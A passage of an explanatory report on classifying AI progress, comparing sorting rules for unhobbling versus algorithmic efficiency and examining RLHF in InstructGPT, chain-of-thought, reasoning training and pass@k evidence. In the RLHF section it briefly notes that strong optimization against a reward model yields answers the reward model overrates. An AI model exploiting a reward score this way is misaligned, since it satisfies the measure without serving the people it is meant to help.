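Davidson and colleagues don't use cost to classify techniques, but they give the figures that a resource rule would need. For each technique, they estimate the one-time training cost as a share of pre-training compute and the cost of an answer as a multiple of the original cost:

| Technique | One-time training cost | Cost of an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned scientific text (Minerva) | about 10% | unchanged |
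| RLHF, with fine-tuning on human examples | about 0.3% | unchanged |
| Fine-tuning a model to use simple tools | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | none | up to 10 times |
| A scaffold that searches through many possible programs | none | about 80 times |

Under the rule, the cleaned text counts as efficiency in both pre-training and fine-tuning, because it lets a developer reach a given score with less training compute without changing the compute needed for each answer. The distinction also helps forecasters, since compute used once per model limits progress differently from compute used for every answer.

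A technique can save training compute while using more inference compute. Chain-of-thought prompting does both, because it lets a smaller model match a larger one but makes the answers longer. One remedy is to compare models at the same inference compute per problem and count only the remaining gain as efficiency. If that compute allows only one answer per problem, majority voting is impossible, so none of its gain would count. The gain from reasoning training would probably split into two parts, one from better reasoning at a given length and one from longer reasoning.

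Whether chain-of-thought prompting uses extra compute depends on which models one compares. In one of the experiments that Davidson and colleagues reviewed, it improved a version of PaLM with 62 billion weights by more than a move to the version with 540 billion did. The larger version uses about 9 times as much compute per token because each token passes through about 9 times as many weights. If the reasoning made answers 10 times longer, the smaller model used about as much compute per answer as the larger one did without it. Chain-of-thought therefore uses more inference compute than the same model answering directly, but roughly as much as the larger model answering directly, and it saves most of the compute needed to train that larger model.

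### Software progress as a single category

Anson Ho, who co-wrote the 2024 study that covered only pre-training, has since adopted a broader category. In his 2026 essay for Epoch AI, he defines software progress as any reduction in the training compute needed for a given level of capability, whether from better algorithms or better data. His examples include the move from LSTMs to transformers, the filtering of training data and OpenAI's first reasoning models. He thinks the usual name, "algorithmic progress", which he has also used, is probably a misnomer because so much of the gain may come from data.

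The optimiser and both uses of the cleaned text fall into this category. A forecaster who uses one category for everything doesn't have to decide whether fine-tuning taught a skill or released it, and can't count the same gain under two headings. This is the safest choice for estimating the total pace of progress.

Some boundaries remain, though. Ho defines the category by training compute and says he will mostly leave aside other kinds of software progress, such as improvements in inference. Prompts and scaffolds leave training unchanged, so it is unclear whether they belong. His appendix nevertheless includes the estimates from Davidson and colleagues, which cover both. It also labels each estimate as pre-training, mostly pre-training or post-training, so he still uses the stage rule when he compares studies.

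A total is also less useful for extrapolation than for describing the past, because a single growth rate combines gains that may not continue together. To explain what has driven software progress, Ho has to separate better data from algorithms whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. If developers stop increasing compute, the gains from those algorithms may stop growing, while better data could continue to help.

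### The contested techniques under each rule

For each technique, the table below compares a model that uses it with the same model without it. In the first row, "unhobbling" means only that the gain comes after pre-training, and in the fourth row it means the technique uses more inference compute.

| Rule | RLHF | Chain-of-thought prompting | Reasoning training | Tools and scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
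| Stage | Unhobbling | Unhobbling | Unhobbling | Unhobbling |
| Effect | Unhobbling | Unhobbling | Disputed | Mixed |
| Measurability | Efficiency | Efficiency | Depends on the test | Depends on the test |
| Resource | Efficiency | Unhobbling | Mixed | Mixed |
| Single category | Software progress | Software progress | Software progress | Software progress |

The stage and effect rules give the same results for RLHF and chain-of-thought prompting, which were the main examples when Aschenbrenner wrote. That may be why people often treat the two rules as interchangeable. The rules give different results for reasoning training, the newest of the four techniques and the one where it matters most whether post-training teaches a model new abilities or releases ones it already has.

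### What outsiders can check

Anyone can apply the stage rule to prompts and scaffolds, because users add them to finished models. But unless a company publishes its training methods, outsiders can't tell whether it used a set of mathematics problems in pre-training, in fine-tuning or in both. Knowing the stage also isn't enough to measure the gain. According to Ho's essay for Epoch AI, there is too little public data on post-training compute to work out a reliable growth trend.

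The effect rule requires testing what the base model could do before post-training. Researchers can do this when a developer releases the base model's weights, but for most leading commercial models, only the company can. Even the company has to choose a test for what the model "already had".

Outsiders can apply the measurability rule more easily. Davidson and colleagues could use published results because the papers reported families of models of different sizes and gave enough detail to estimate the training compute. Aschenbrenner notes that the leading laboratories have stopped publishing their efficiency improvements, so the rule works better for older techniques than for current ones.

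To apply the resource rule, a customer can often count the tokens in an answer and see the price. Token counts can show that one setting of a model uses 10 times as many tokens as another. But the customer can't work out the compute used per token, because it depends on the model's size and how the company runs it, and the price also includes a profit margin. Applying the rule to training requires the developer's own records.

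Even estimating software progress as a single category requires facts that companies often withhold. One is each model's total training compute, which Ho says outsiders often don't know. Another is whether a model was distilled from a larger one. Researchers usually leave out the compute that trained the larger model, so they record a large gain in efficiency, and they can't correct it unless the company discloses the distillation.

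## RLHF and instruction tuning

Two of the sorting rules class RLHF as unhobbling and two class it as efficiency. Outsiders can examine this disagreement closely in the early case of InstructGPT, a set of models that OpenAI made from GPT-3, because OpenAI published the data sizes, compute and test scores. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI made the models.

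### From demonstrations to reinforcement learning

GPT-3 had learned to continue text from the internet, so it often treated an instruction as text to continue. Ouyang and colleagues picked an example to show how InstructGPT differed. The prompt asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more story assignments, while InstructGPT wrote the story.

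The training had three steps:

1. **Demonstrations.** OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to instructions, and fine-tuned GPT-3 to reproduce them. This step alone is instruction tuning. It teaches the model to answer an instruction instead of continuing it.
2. **A reward model.** The contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' answers to the same prompt. OpenAI then trained a second model to give each answer a score that predicts these rankings. Demonstrations contain only good answers, so the rankings add information about which of a model's own answers are worse.
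3. **Reinforcement learning.** The fine-tuned model answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and the training algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. This extends the contractors' preferences to hundreds of thousands of answers that nobody has to read.

The reward model turns a difference in scores into a predicted preference:

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

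If the reward model gives two answers equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%. Too much optimization against this score can produce answers that the reward model overrates, so the third step, reinforcement learning, subtracts a penalty from the score as the model moves away from its fine-tuned version. OpenAI also mixed in ordinary pre-training text because reinforcement learning had lowered the model's scores on several standard language tests.

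| Step | Data | Share of GPT-3's pre-training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | about 13,000 prompts | 0.13% |
| Reward model | rankings for 33,000 prompts | under 0.01% |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,000 prompts, no new human judgements | 1.6% |

The first and last shares come from the compute that Ouyang and colleagues report for the largest model, and make up nearly all of the 1.8% total. Davidson and colleagues put the total at only about 0.3%. They counted the tokens in the demonstrations and in the answers during reinforcement learning, but left out the pre-training text, although OpenAI used eight examples of it for every answer. That omission probably explains much of the gap. RLHF used little compute compared with pre-training on either figure, though neither figure includes the contractors' time.

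### The InstructGPT experiment

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT in three sizes, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion weights, and compared each with plain GPT-3 models of the same design. They took the test prompts from customers whose prompts they had not used in training. Contractors judged which answers they preferred, and the only qualities they were told to reward were helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness.

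Human labelers preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT to those of the largest GPT-3, which has over 100 times as many weights. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. Plain GPT-3 is a weak baseline, since a user can improve it by putting a few examples of good answers in the prompt. When GPT-3 was given such a prompt, labelers preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time.

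A second group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences, so it is unlikely that InstructGPT had merely learned the tastes of the first group of 40. In tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT invented information in 21% of answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

### Gains from nothing to 3,900

From this experiment, Davidson and colleagues derived compute-equivalent gains (CEGs) of over 3,900 for following instructions and over 130 on three language benchmarks, and found no gain on many others.

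The figure of 3,900 comes from multiplying two comparisons based on preference ratings. Fine-tuning on demonstrations improved on the prompted GPT-3 by more than a 30-fold increase in model size did, and reinforcement learning added more than a further 130-fold increase did. All sizes of GPT-3 were trained on the same amount of text, so training compute is proportional to size, and the product is 30 × 130 = 3,900 times the compute. Nobody tested a GPT-3 with that much compute. The prompt had also helped more than a 130-fold increase in size, and including that factor would take the total past 500,000.

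This score measures what the training optimised. The reward model was trained to predict which answers contractors prefer, reinforcement learning trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly, and contractors then judged those answers by which they preferred. Davidson and colleagues call the figure overly optimistic for this reason. Pre-training optimises text prediction instead, so extra pre-training compute improves preference ratings only indirectly.

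The benchmark scores that Ouyang and colleagues publish show why the other two figures differ so much:

| Test | GPT-3, 1.3B | GPT-3, 175B | InstructGPT, 1.3B | InstructGPT, 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 19.3% | 25.1% | 28.5% | 68.9% |
| TruthfulQA, true | 31.2% | 28.4% | 29.7% | 71.2% |
| Summarisation, overlap with reference | 0.182 | 0.196 | 0.214 | 0.220 |
| HellaSwag | 54.9% | 78.1% | 55.2% | 80.7% |
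| DROP | 17.7 | 27.5 | 14.7 | 15.2 |

TruthfulQA tests models on questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. In the first row, the small InstructGPT beats the large GPT-3, which gives the CEG of over 130, but the extra compute had improved plain GPT-3 by only 6 points. The second row ignores whether an answer is informative. The small InstructGPT still beats the large GPT-3 there, so the same method would again give a CEG of over 130. But the small InstructGPT scores lower than the plain GPT-3 of the same size. RLHF didn't help the small model here, and the CEG is huge only because the larger GPT-3 did worse than the smaller one.

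Summarisation is a similar case, because plain GPT-3 barely improved with size. Davidson and colleagues count two summarisation benchmarks, one of news articles and one of Reddit posts, but Ouyang and colleagues report identical scores on both for all twelve models. This looks like a copying error, and if it is, the CEG of over 130 rests on two benchmarks instead of three.

HellaSwag tests whether a model can identify the most sensible continuation of a short description, and DROP tests whether it can answer questions that require reasoning about a passage. More pre-training compute greatly improves scores on both. RLHF barely improved the small model's score on HellaSwag and lowered its score on DROP. These tests also differ greatly from the tasks the training was meant to improve. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of requests from OpenAI's customers, while open-ended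 writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

On DROP, the large InstructGPT scored 15.2 and GPT-3 scored 27.5 without worked examples in the prompt. With a few examples, the scores rose to 33.3 and 35.3. RLHF had left most of the ability intact but made the model less likely to use it by default.

### Selecting among answers the model already has

If RLHF can hide an ability without removing it, it may also bring out abilities without creating them. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, set out how that would work. Training that maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from an earlier model has a known ideal solution:

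new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(reward / β)

The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. InstructGPT used 0.02, which is weak. Suppose one answer is initially 1,000 times less likely than another. For the two to become equally likely, the rarer answer's reward must be higher by only 0.02 × ln 1,000, or about 0.14 points. By the reward model's formula, people would prefer an answer with that lead 53% of the time. Real training may fall short of this ideal, and the added pre-training text limits the change further, but the calculation shows that a slight preference can greatly change how often a model gives answers it could already produce.

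An answer with zero probability before RLHF still has zero probability afterwards. Language models give almost every text some tiny probability, so Li and Liu instead consider what a model can produce within a practical number of attempts. They use "elicitation" for training that makes a model produce such answers more reliably, and "creation" for training that makes new answers possible within that limit. They count much instruction following, formatting and style as elicitation. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning involved 256,000 answers in all, so it had little chance of directly rewarding an answer the model would give once in a billion attempts.

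The experiment supports this view. Over 96% of the training prompts were in English, yet InstructGPT could follow instructions in French. It answered questions about computer code more reliably than GPT-3, but GPT-3 already gave an answer to one such question about half the time. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly a million examples from public collections of language tasks, contractors rated its outputs slightly below those of the model fine-tuned on the 13,000 demonstrations. If fine-tuning had mainly taught new skills, the million examples should have had the advantage. Showing the model the kind of answer people wanted seems to have mattered more.

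In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) measure how much information a model needs to perform a task by looking for the shortest program that reaches a given score when it can use the model's weights. The program can contain a prompt, examples for further training or a small set of extra weights. If a few hundred bytes are enough, nearly all the information the task requires must already be in the model.

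A 545-byte program raised the score of Olmo3-32B, an openly released model, to 72.2% on GSM8K, a school mathematics test. Without such a program, none of the three base models tested scored above 29.6%. Reaching 78.4% took about 150 kilobytes, roughly 275 times as much information, and even the largest programs did not do substantially better.

This helps to explain an apparently conflicting result in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on increasing numbers of examples. Performance kept rising along a power law, much as it does with more pre-training, and suitable post-training also made models better at using new knowledge. They conclude that it is at best an over-simplification to say that post-training teaches only style and format. Both findings can hold if a little training brings out most of what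 a base model can do on a task and further training slowly adds to it.

Fine-tuning seems to add skills more easily than facts. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reviews earlier research in which about 1,000 examples were enough to make a model follow instructions, and fine-tuning mostly changed stylistic words. It also cites evidence that forcing new knowledge into a model during fine-tuning makes it fabricate more information. Raghavendra and colleagues' result suggests that this depends on how developers train the model.

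Vergara-Browne and colleagues find no principled length at which a program stops being short, so their measure doesn't supply the cutoff that the effect rule lacks. It does show that whether a model "already has the ability" is a matter of degree, which it quantifies.

### The case for calling it efficiency

With RLHF, a model with 1.3 billion weights did a job for which customers would otherwise have needed one with 175 billion. On that job, RLHF was a gain in algorithmic efficiency, and it also saved inference compute. Ouyang and colleagues argue that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on RLHF was a better investment than training larger models.

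RLHF saves compute only on the tasks it improves. The small InstructGPT scored 55% on HellaSwag, against 78% for the large GPT-3, so a developer who needed the abilities HellaSwag tests still had to pay for the larger model. A better optimiser would have reduced the compute needed for both kinds of task. This difference matters more to a forecaster than whether RLHF is called unhobbling or algorithmic efficiency, because adding 3.6 orders of magnitude (a factor of 3,900) to a model's effective compute implies gains on every test where scores improve with compute.

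The case for counting instruction tuning as algorithmic efficiency is stronger when the demonstrations come from a more capable model. Davidson and colleagues describe Orca, a 2023 model with 13 billion weights. Its developers used distillation for the instruction tuning, fine-tuning it on some six million detailed answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Orca roughly matched ChatGPT across a broad range of tests, for an estimated CEG of about 10, and the fine-tuning took about 2.5% of its pre-training compute. Li and Liu point out that such data can pass on behaviour the smaller model would never have produced by itself, so the same training procedure can create new abilities in some cases and bring out existing ones in others.

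### Larger post-training runs

InstructGPT used 13,000 demonstrations, which is few even compared with Orca's six million. Post-training has become more important since then, although companies publish too little to show how much compute it now takes. Its growth weakens one of the main arguments for calling it unhobbling, which is that post-training is too small to teach a model very much. That is probably true of a run that takes 2% of pre-training compute, but it may not be true of one half as large as pre-training.

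Modern post-training also mixes instruction data with mathematics, code and other material. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested SmolLM3, a small open model, before and after post-training. The pre-trained version scored at most 58.4% on GSM8K with any of their methods, while the post-trained version scored 82.8%. Selection alone can't easily explain that gain. However, the post-training data included the GSM8K training problems, so the extra 24 points may partly reflect practice on that kind of problem. The score on a test of instruction following rose from 49.6% to 70.5%, with the same complication.

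Even so, most of the gain came from pre-training. In Olmo3-7B, the best GSM8K score was 1.1% with random weights and 67.6% after pre-training. After post-training, very short programs were enough to reach high scores, whereas the pre-trained model had needed hundreds of kilobytes. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) argues that whether reinforcement learning creates abilities may have no single answer, because it depends on the state of the base model when post-training begins. If a developer added more worked mathematics to pre-training, the same post-training run could therefore bring out abilities the model already had instead of teaching it new ones.

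Larger runs also make it harder to ignore the compute that a technique itself uses. If a technique has a compute-equivalent gain of 10 and uses 2% of pre-training compute, the developer still saves a factor of 9.8 overall. If it uses as much compute as pre-training, the saving is only a factor of 5. A forecaster who already includes post-training in total compute has to avoid counting it twice.

Unhobbling is the better label for RLHF as OpenAI practised it in 2022. The training was small, a good prompt achieved part of the same effect, and the gains were largest in how the model responded and smallest where performance depended on pre-training. RLHF's compute-equivalent gain (CEG) measures a real saving on instruction following but shouldn't be counted towards a total for general capability. The label doesn't necessarily fit everything developers now do after pre-training. To decide whether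 it fits a current model, a forecaster would need to know what the base model could do on the task and what the post-training data contained.

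## Chain-of-thought and reasoning training

Unlike RLHF, chain-of-thought increases the compute needed for each answer. It began as a prompting technique, and developers later built a new stage of training around it. Forecasters often record the whole change as one gain from "reasoning", although it combines the effects of a better method, more training compute and longer answers.

### A prompt that needs no training

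In 2022, Wei and colleagues added a few worked examples to a model's prompt, with the intermediate steps written out before each answer. The model then wrote out its own steps when given a new question. Davidson and colleagues point out that this didn't specialise the model in any one task. They estimate that the technique uses up to 10 times the inference compute, based on the length of the reasoning in the examples compared with the bare answers.

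The benefit depended on the task. On two sets of math word problems, GSM8K and MAWPS, prompting PaLM in this way had a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of about 9. Gains on other math tests were smaller. The gain was much larger on an artificial task in which the model joins letters taken from several words. On that task, the prompt improved the smallest PaLM's performance more than a 67-fold increase in model size did.

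Joining letters requires almost no knowledge but several steps in sequence, and a model does only a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes. Writing out the steps spreads the work over more tokens and lets the model build on earlier results.

### Training a model to reason at length

Prompting alone limits a model to the reasoning habits it learned from its training text. Reasoning training improves those habits by trial and error. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as the standard method. The model attempts a problem several times, writing a new chain of thought each time. A program checks each final answer, but not the steps leading to it, against the known solution or, for code, a set of tests. The training algorithm then makes successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely.

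GRPO, the most widely used algorithm of this kind, scores each attempt against the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are correct. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so the algorithm strongly reinforces the two correct ones. If all eight attempts fail, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem. The 2026 survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* cites a formal proof that methods of this family can't make progress when the base model never produces a correct answer.

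Over thousands of problems, reasoning training reinforces whatever leads to right answers more often. Listing the possible cases, checking a result and starting again after a mistake can all help, and they all make the chain of thought longer. Through this practice, the model learns to write a long chain of thought without the user having to ask for one. The method works best where a program can check the answer, so it was first used for mathematics and programming.

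Companies use the term "reasoning training" for different methods. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, made one version of its R1 model by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. Others first fine-tune the model on written examples of good reasoning, sometimes taken from a stronger model (a form of distillation). The difference affects whether the training adds ability.

### The gain in units of pre-training compute

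In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI published an estimate of o1's gain over GPT-4o. They fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens near 0% and 100%, to benchmark scores and estimated pre-training compute for OpenAI's GPT models. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, the curve reached o1's score at about 9 times GPT-4o's compute, so o1's CEG was about 9.

Ho and Berg repeated the calculation on two mathematics tests, MATH level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME, which imitates an American competition. They also compared GPT-4o with several versions of o1 and with its successor, o3, and compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of around 10. That range spans two orders of magnitude (OOMs), as much as Aschenbrenner expects from four years of progress in algorithmic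 efficiency.

Much of the uncertainty comes from the pairs of models being compared. The calculation needs a reasoning model and the same model before reasoning training, and companies rarely say which model they started from. For example, OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. Ho and Berg had too few data points to fit curves for DeepSeek, Qwen or Grok. Comparing DeepSeek's R1 with DeepSeek-V3, the obvious "before" model, would also miss some of the gain, because V3 had learned partly from the outputs of an earlier version of R1.

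The fitted curve is itself biased because it attributes all of the improvement in newer GPT models to compute, when those models also had better pre-training methods. This overstates the effect of extra compute, so a smaller increase seems enough to match o1, and the CEG comes out too low. A company also could not always build the hypothetical larger model, since at the upper end of the estimates there may not be enough text to train it on.

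The gain was fairly broad. Ho and Berg compared the average scores of reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts on every benchmark for which they had both. About 10% of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, and most of the others improved by more than 5 percentage points. RLHF, by comparison, had a very large measured effect on following instructions and none on many standard tests. The benchmarks with little or no gain from reasoning included one on writing fiction and one on guessing where a photograph was taken. OpenAI also reportedly found that o1-preview was hardly better than GPT-4o at personal writing.

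Ho and Berg suspect that reasoning training helps less when answers are hard to check, but they mention AidanBench, which tests open-ended creative answers, as an exception. On it, o1 beat GPT-4.5, a model without reasoning training that OpenAI probably trained with more compute. Benchmarks tend to consist of questions with checkable answers, so the share of ordinary work that gains nothing from reasoning training is probably higher than 10%.

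### Better answers or longer answers

A CEG of 10 doesn't show how much of the gain came from training and how much from the extra tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet offers a way to separate them, because users can turn off its "extended thinking" or change its token budget without changing the weights. Ho and Berg assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with some reasoning training added. This is plausible, since Anthropic describes the version without extended thinking as an upgrade of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it hasn't confirmed that nothing else changed.

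On that assumption, the gain from Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7 with thinking switched off measures the effect of the training, and the further gain from switching thinking on measures the effect of longer thinking. The two contributed about equally in orders of magnitude, so a total CEG of 10 would be the product of two factors of about 3.2.

But even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers use two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Some of the gain that Ho and Berg assign to training therefore came from extra inference compute. They mention this as a source of uncertainty but don't correct for it.

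Toby Ord (2025), in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, did make the correction, using the same data and the same assumption about the two models. He plotted each version's score against the number of tokens it wrote. The scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose along a roughly straight line with each doubling of tokens, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet sat slightly below that line. The vertical gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the line is the improvement from training at the same answer length. The rest of the improvement came from using more tokens.

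| Test | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH level 5, the further 28 points required chains about 30 times as long. That is about 19 points per tenfold increase in tokens, so chains two to three times as long would by themselves add 6 to 9 points. Adding the 6 points that remain at equal length gives 12 to 15 of the total 34. Dividing the gain at the thinking switch, as Ho and Berg did, would therefore attribute roughly 35–45% of it to training, while dividing it at equal length attributes 18%. The calculation is rough, because the two-to-three-times figure is an average over several tests, but it accounts for most of the apparent disagreement. Some of the rest comes from units,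 since Ord counts percentage points while Ho and Berg count orders of magnitude of compute.

Ord's result is based on one pair of models from one company. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had other improvements, reasoning training would have contributed even less, which would strengthen his conclusion. His assumption that scores rise in a straight line is less secure, because scores can't exceed 100%. This matters most on the mock AIME, although Ord reports that longer answers still account for most of the gain with an S-shaped curve.

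The gain attributed to training also depends on the output length at which the models are compared. Ord compares them at the short length that Claude 3.5 Sonnet normally uses, where training adds 6 points on MATH level 5. If both models had to write 30 times as much, training would account for all 34 points if Claude 3.5 Sonnet couldn't use the extra tokens, but still only 6 if it gained as much from them as the reasoning-trained model. The true figure is probably in between, since even a model without reasoning training can use extra tokens for majority voting.

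Ord recognises that training taught the model to use long chains productively. He finds that most of the improvement requires more compute for every answer, but this doesn't mean that users could have had most of it without the training.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Researchers can test how much of a model's reasoning ability existed before reinforcement learning by giving the model from before that training many attempts at each problem. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared open models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. It used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 shows how many problems the model can solve given 256 attempts and someone to recognise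 a right answer among them.

The trained models did better with one attempt, but the untrained models usually caught up and overtook them after tens or hundreds. In one experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Solved at the first attempt | Solved at least once in 256 |
|---|---|---|
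| None | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Reasoning training nearly tripled accuracy but reduced the set of problems the model could solve. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME competition, the base model solved 23 at least once and a trained version solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already produce, but doesn't give it new ones.

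Their own results are less uniform. They also tested six reinforcement learning algorithms on MATH500, an easier set of problems. After 256 attempts, all six trained models were slightly ahead of the base model, at 96.4–97.4% against 96.2%. The differences amount to only a few problems, but they don't show a loss. Longer training brought one of the models down to 95.4%. How far the range narrows seems to depend on how hard the test is and how long the model is trained.

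One objection is that a base model can guess the right answer. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. They used another language model to judge the reasoning and checked that model's reliability by hand. On this stricter measure, a trained model with 32 billion weights beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. They also explain how rewarding only answers can improve reasoning. If sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning, it earns a higher reward on average, so training makes it more common.

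Guessing probably can't explain the whole pattern, though. Yue and colleagues read the successful attempts on the hardest word problems that the models could solve. The base model reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of the 25 it solved, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. They also found that base models overtook trained ones after many attempts at programming problems, where a program has to pass every test and a lucky guess is very unlikely. Wen and colleagues, however, cite another team whose trained model kept its lead on recent programming problems after many attempts.

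Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@256 falls but argue that the fall hides real gains. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its success rate *p* is about 1/8, so it will almost certainly succeed within 256 attempts. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256 further, but it makes the model's answers less varied, which can leave it unable to solve other problems. In a standard run, most of the training goes to problems like this.

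Chen and colleagues tracked the problems that a 7-billion-weight base model had failed in all 256 attempts. During training, the model learned to solve some of them but lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems. When they trained it only on problems it had just failed in all eight attempts, making those failed attempts less likely, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. A refined version of this method scored within half a point of the base model on three tests and beat it by 63.3% to 53.3% on the 2025 AIME, a difference of only three problems out of 30.

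A model can fail a problem 256 times and still be capable of solving it. With a 0.1% chance of success per attempt, it would fail all 256 about 77% of the time. If training raised that chance to 2%, the model would succeed at least once 99% of the time, and the problem would appear to have become solvable. Researchers could call this either a new ability or a 20-fold increase in the frequency of an old one.

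*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) takes a position between the two sides. The chance of getting a long solution right is the product of the chances of getting each step right. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time will complete 20 steps correctly in about 1 of 1,250 attempts. If practice on easier problems raises the per-step rate to 95%, the model succeeds in more than a third of attempts. It has learned no new kind of step, but it can now solve problems that it would almost never have solved before. Li and Liu count an ability as created when an answer comes within a practical number of attempts, so this can count as creation under their definition.

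Researchers have also examined models' internal activity during training, with mixed results. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a small open model through 13 stages of reinforcement learning on school mathematics. They planted errors in its working and measured how well they could detect them from its internal activity. Detection was about equally good at every stage, which they take as evidence that training hadn't changed the underlying reasoning. However, accuracy had risen only from 58.0% to 61.3%, so there was little improvement to explain. Pass@256 also rose, from 94.5% to 96.9%, but that is only about three more of the 128 problems tested.

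*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were inactive early in training and active by the end. The paper interprets these as reasoning behaviour that training built from scratch. That inference isn't secure, because a feature could exist in the model without being active on the test problems. The two studies also tracked different things, so both could be right. A model may represent arithmetic mistakes as it did before training while acquiring a few new reasoning behaviours.

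Distillation gives a clearer result. Yue and colleagues tested a model with 7 billion weights that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on long chains of thought from R1, a much stronger model. The fine-tuned model beat its base model at every number of attempts. The reasoning training of a commercial model may combine this kind of fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, so a finding about reinforcement learning alone doesn't show what the whole process adds.

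In short runs on models of up to 32 billion weights, the experiments suggest that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing solutions easier to reach and probably brings a few new ones within range. Leading companies train larger models for longer and on more varied tasks, so these results may not hold for them. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord's work, asserts that more reinforcement learning has opened up tasks that no amount of extra inference compute would have allowed before, including many of METR's. That may well be true, but the claim isn't backed by a test of the base models over many attempts, which only the companies could run on their own.

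### Separate entries for method, training and inference

Much of the confusion over reasoning models goes away if a forecaster records their gains under separate entries:

| Entry | What increases | When the cost falls | Place in a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method | The score at equal training compute and equal answer length | In research, once | Algorithmic efficiency or unhobbling, depending on the sorting rule |
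| More reinforcement learning | Operations used in post-training | Once per model | Training compute |
| Longer chains of thought | Tokens per answer | With every answer | Inference compute |

The dispute over new abilities affects only the first entry. The other two are amounts of compute, which a company can count even if outsiders can't.

The first entry, the central estimate of 10 for reasoning models, changes a great deal if the number of tokens is held fixed. By Ord's shares, 18% of the gain on MATH level 5 remains at equal length, along with about 37% on GPQA Diamond and 8% on the mock AIME. If percentage points converted into orders of magnitude at a constant rate, the CEG would fall from 10, which is one order of magnitude, to about 1.5, 2.4 and 1.2 respectively. These conversions are rough, because real curves bend and the comparison is at the short length, where the training helps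 least. Still, a forecaster who adds a full order of magnitude to algorithmic efficiency is counting a large amount of inference compute as part of it.

The remaining gain also reflects some extra training compute. Ho and Berg think that the early reasoning models took less than 20% more training compute than their counterparts, a factor of at most 1.2. This extra compute would leave a modest gain for the method itself on MATH level 5 and GPQA Diamond, but it could account for all of the remaining gain on the mock AIME.

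#### Compute for reinforcement learning

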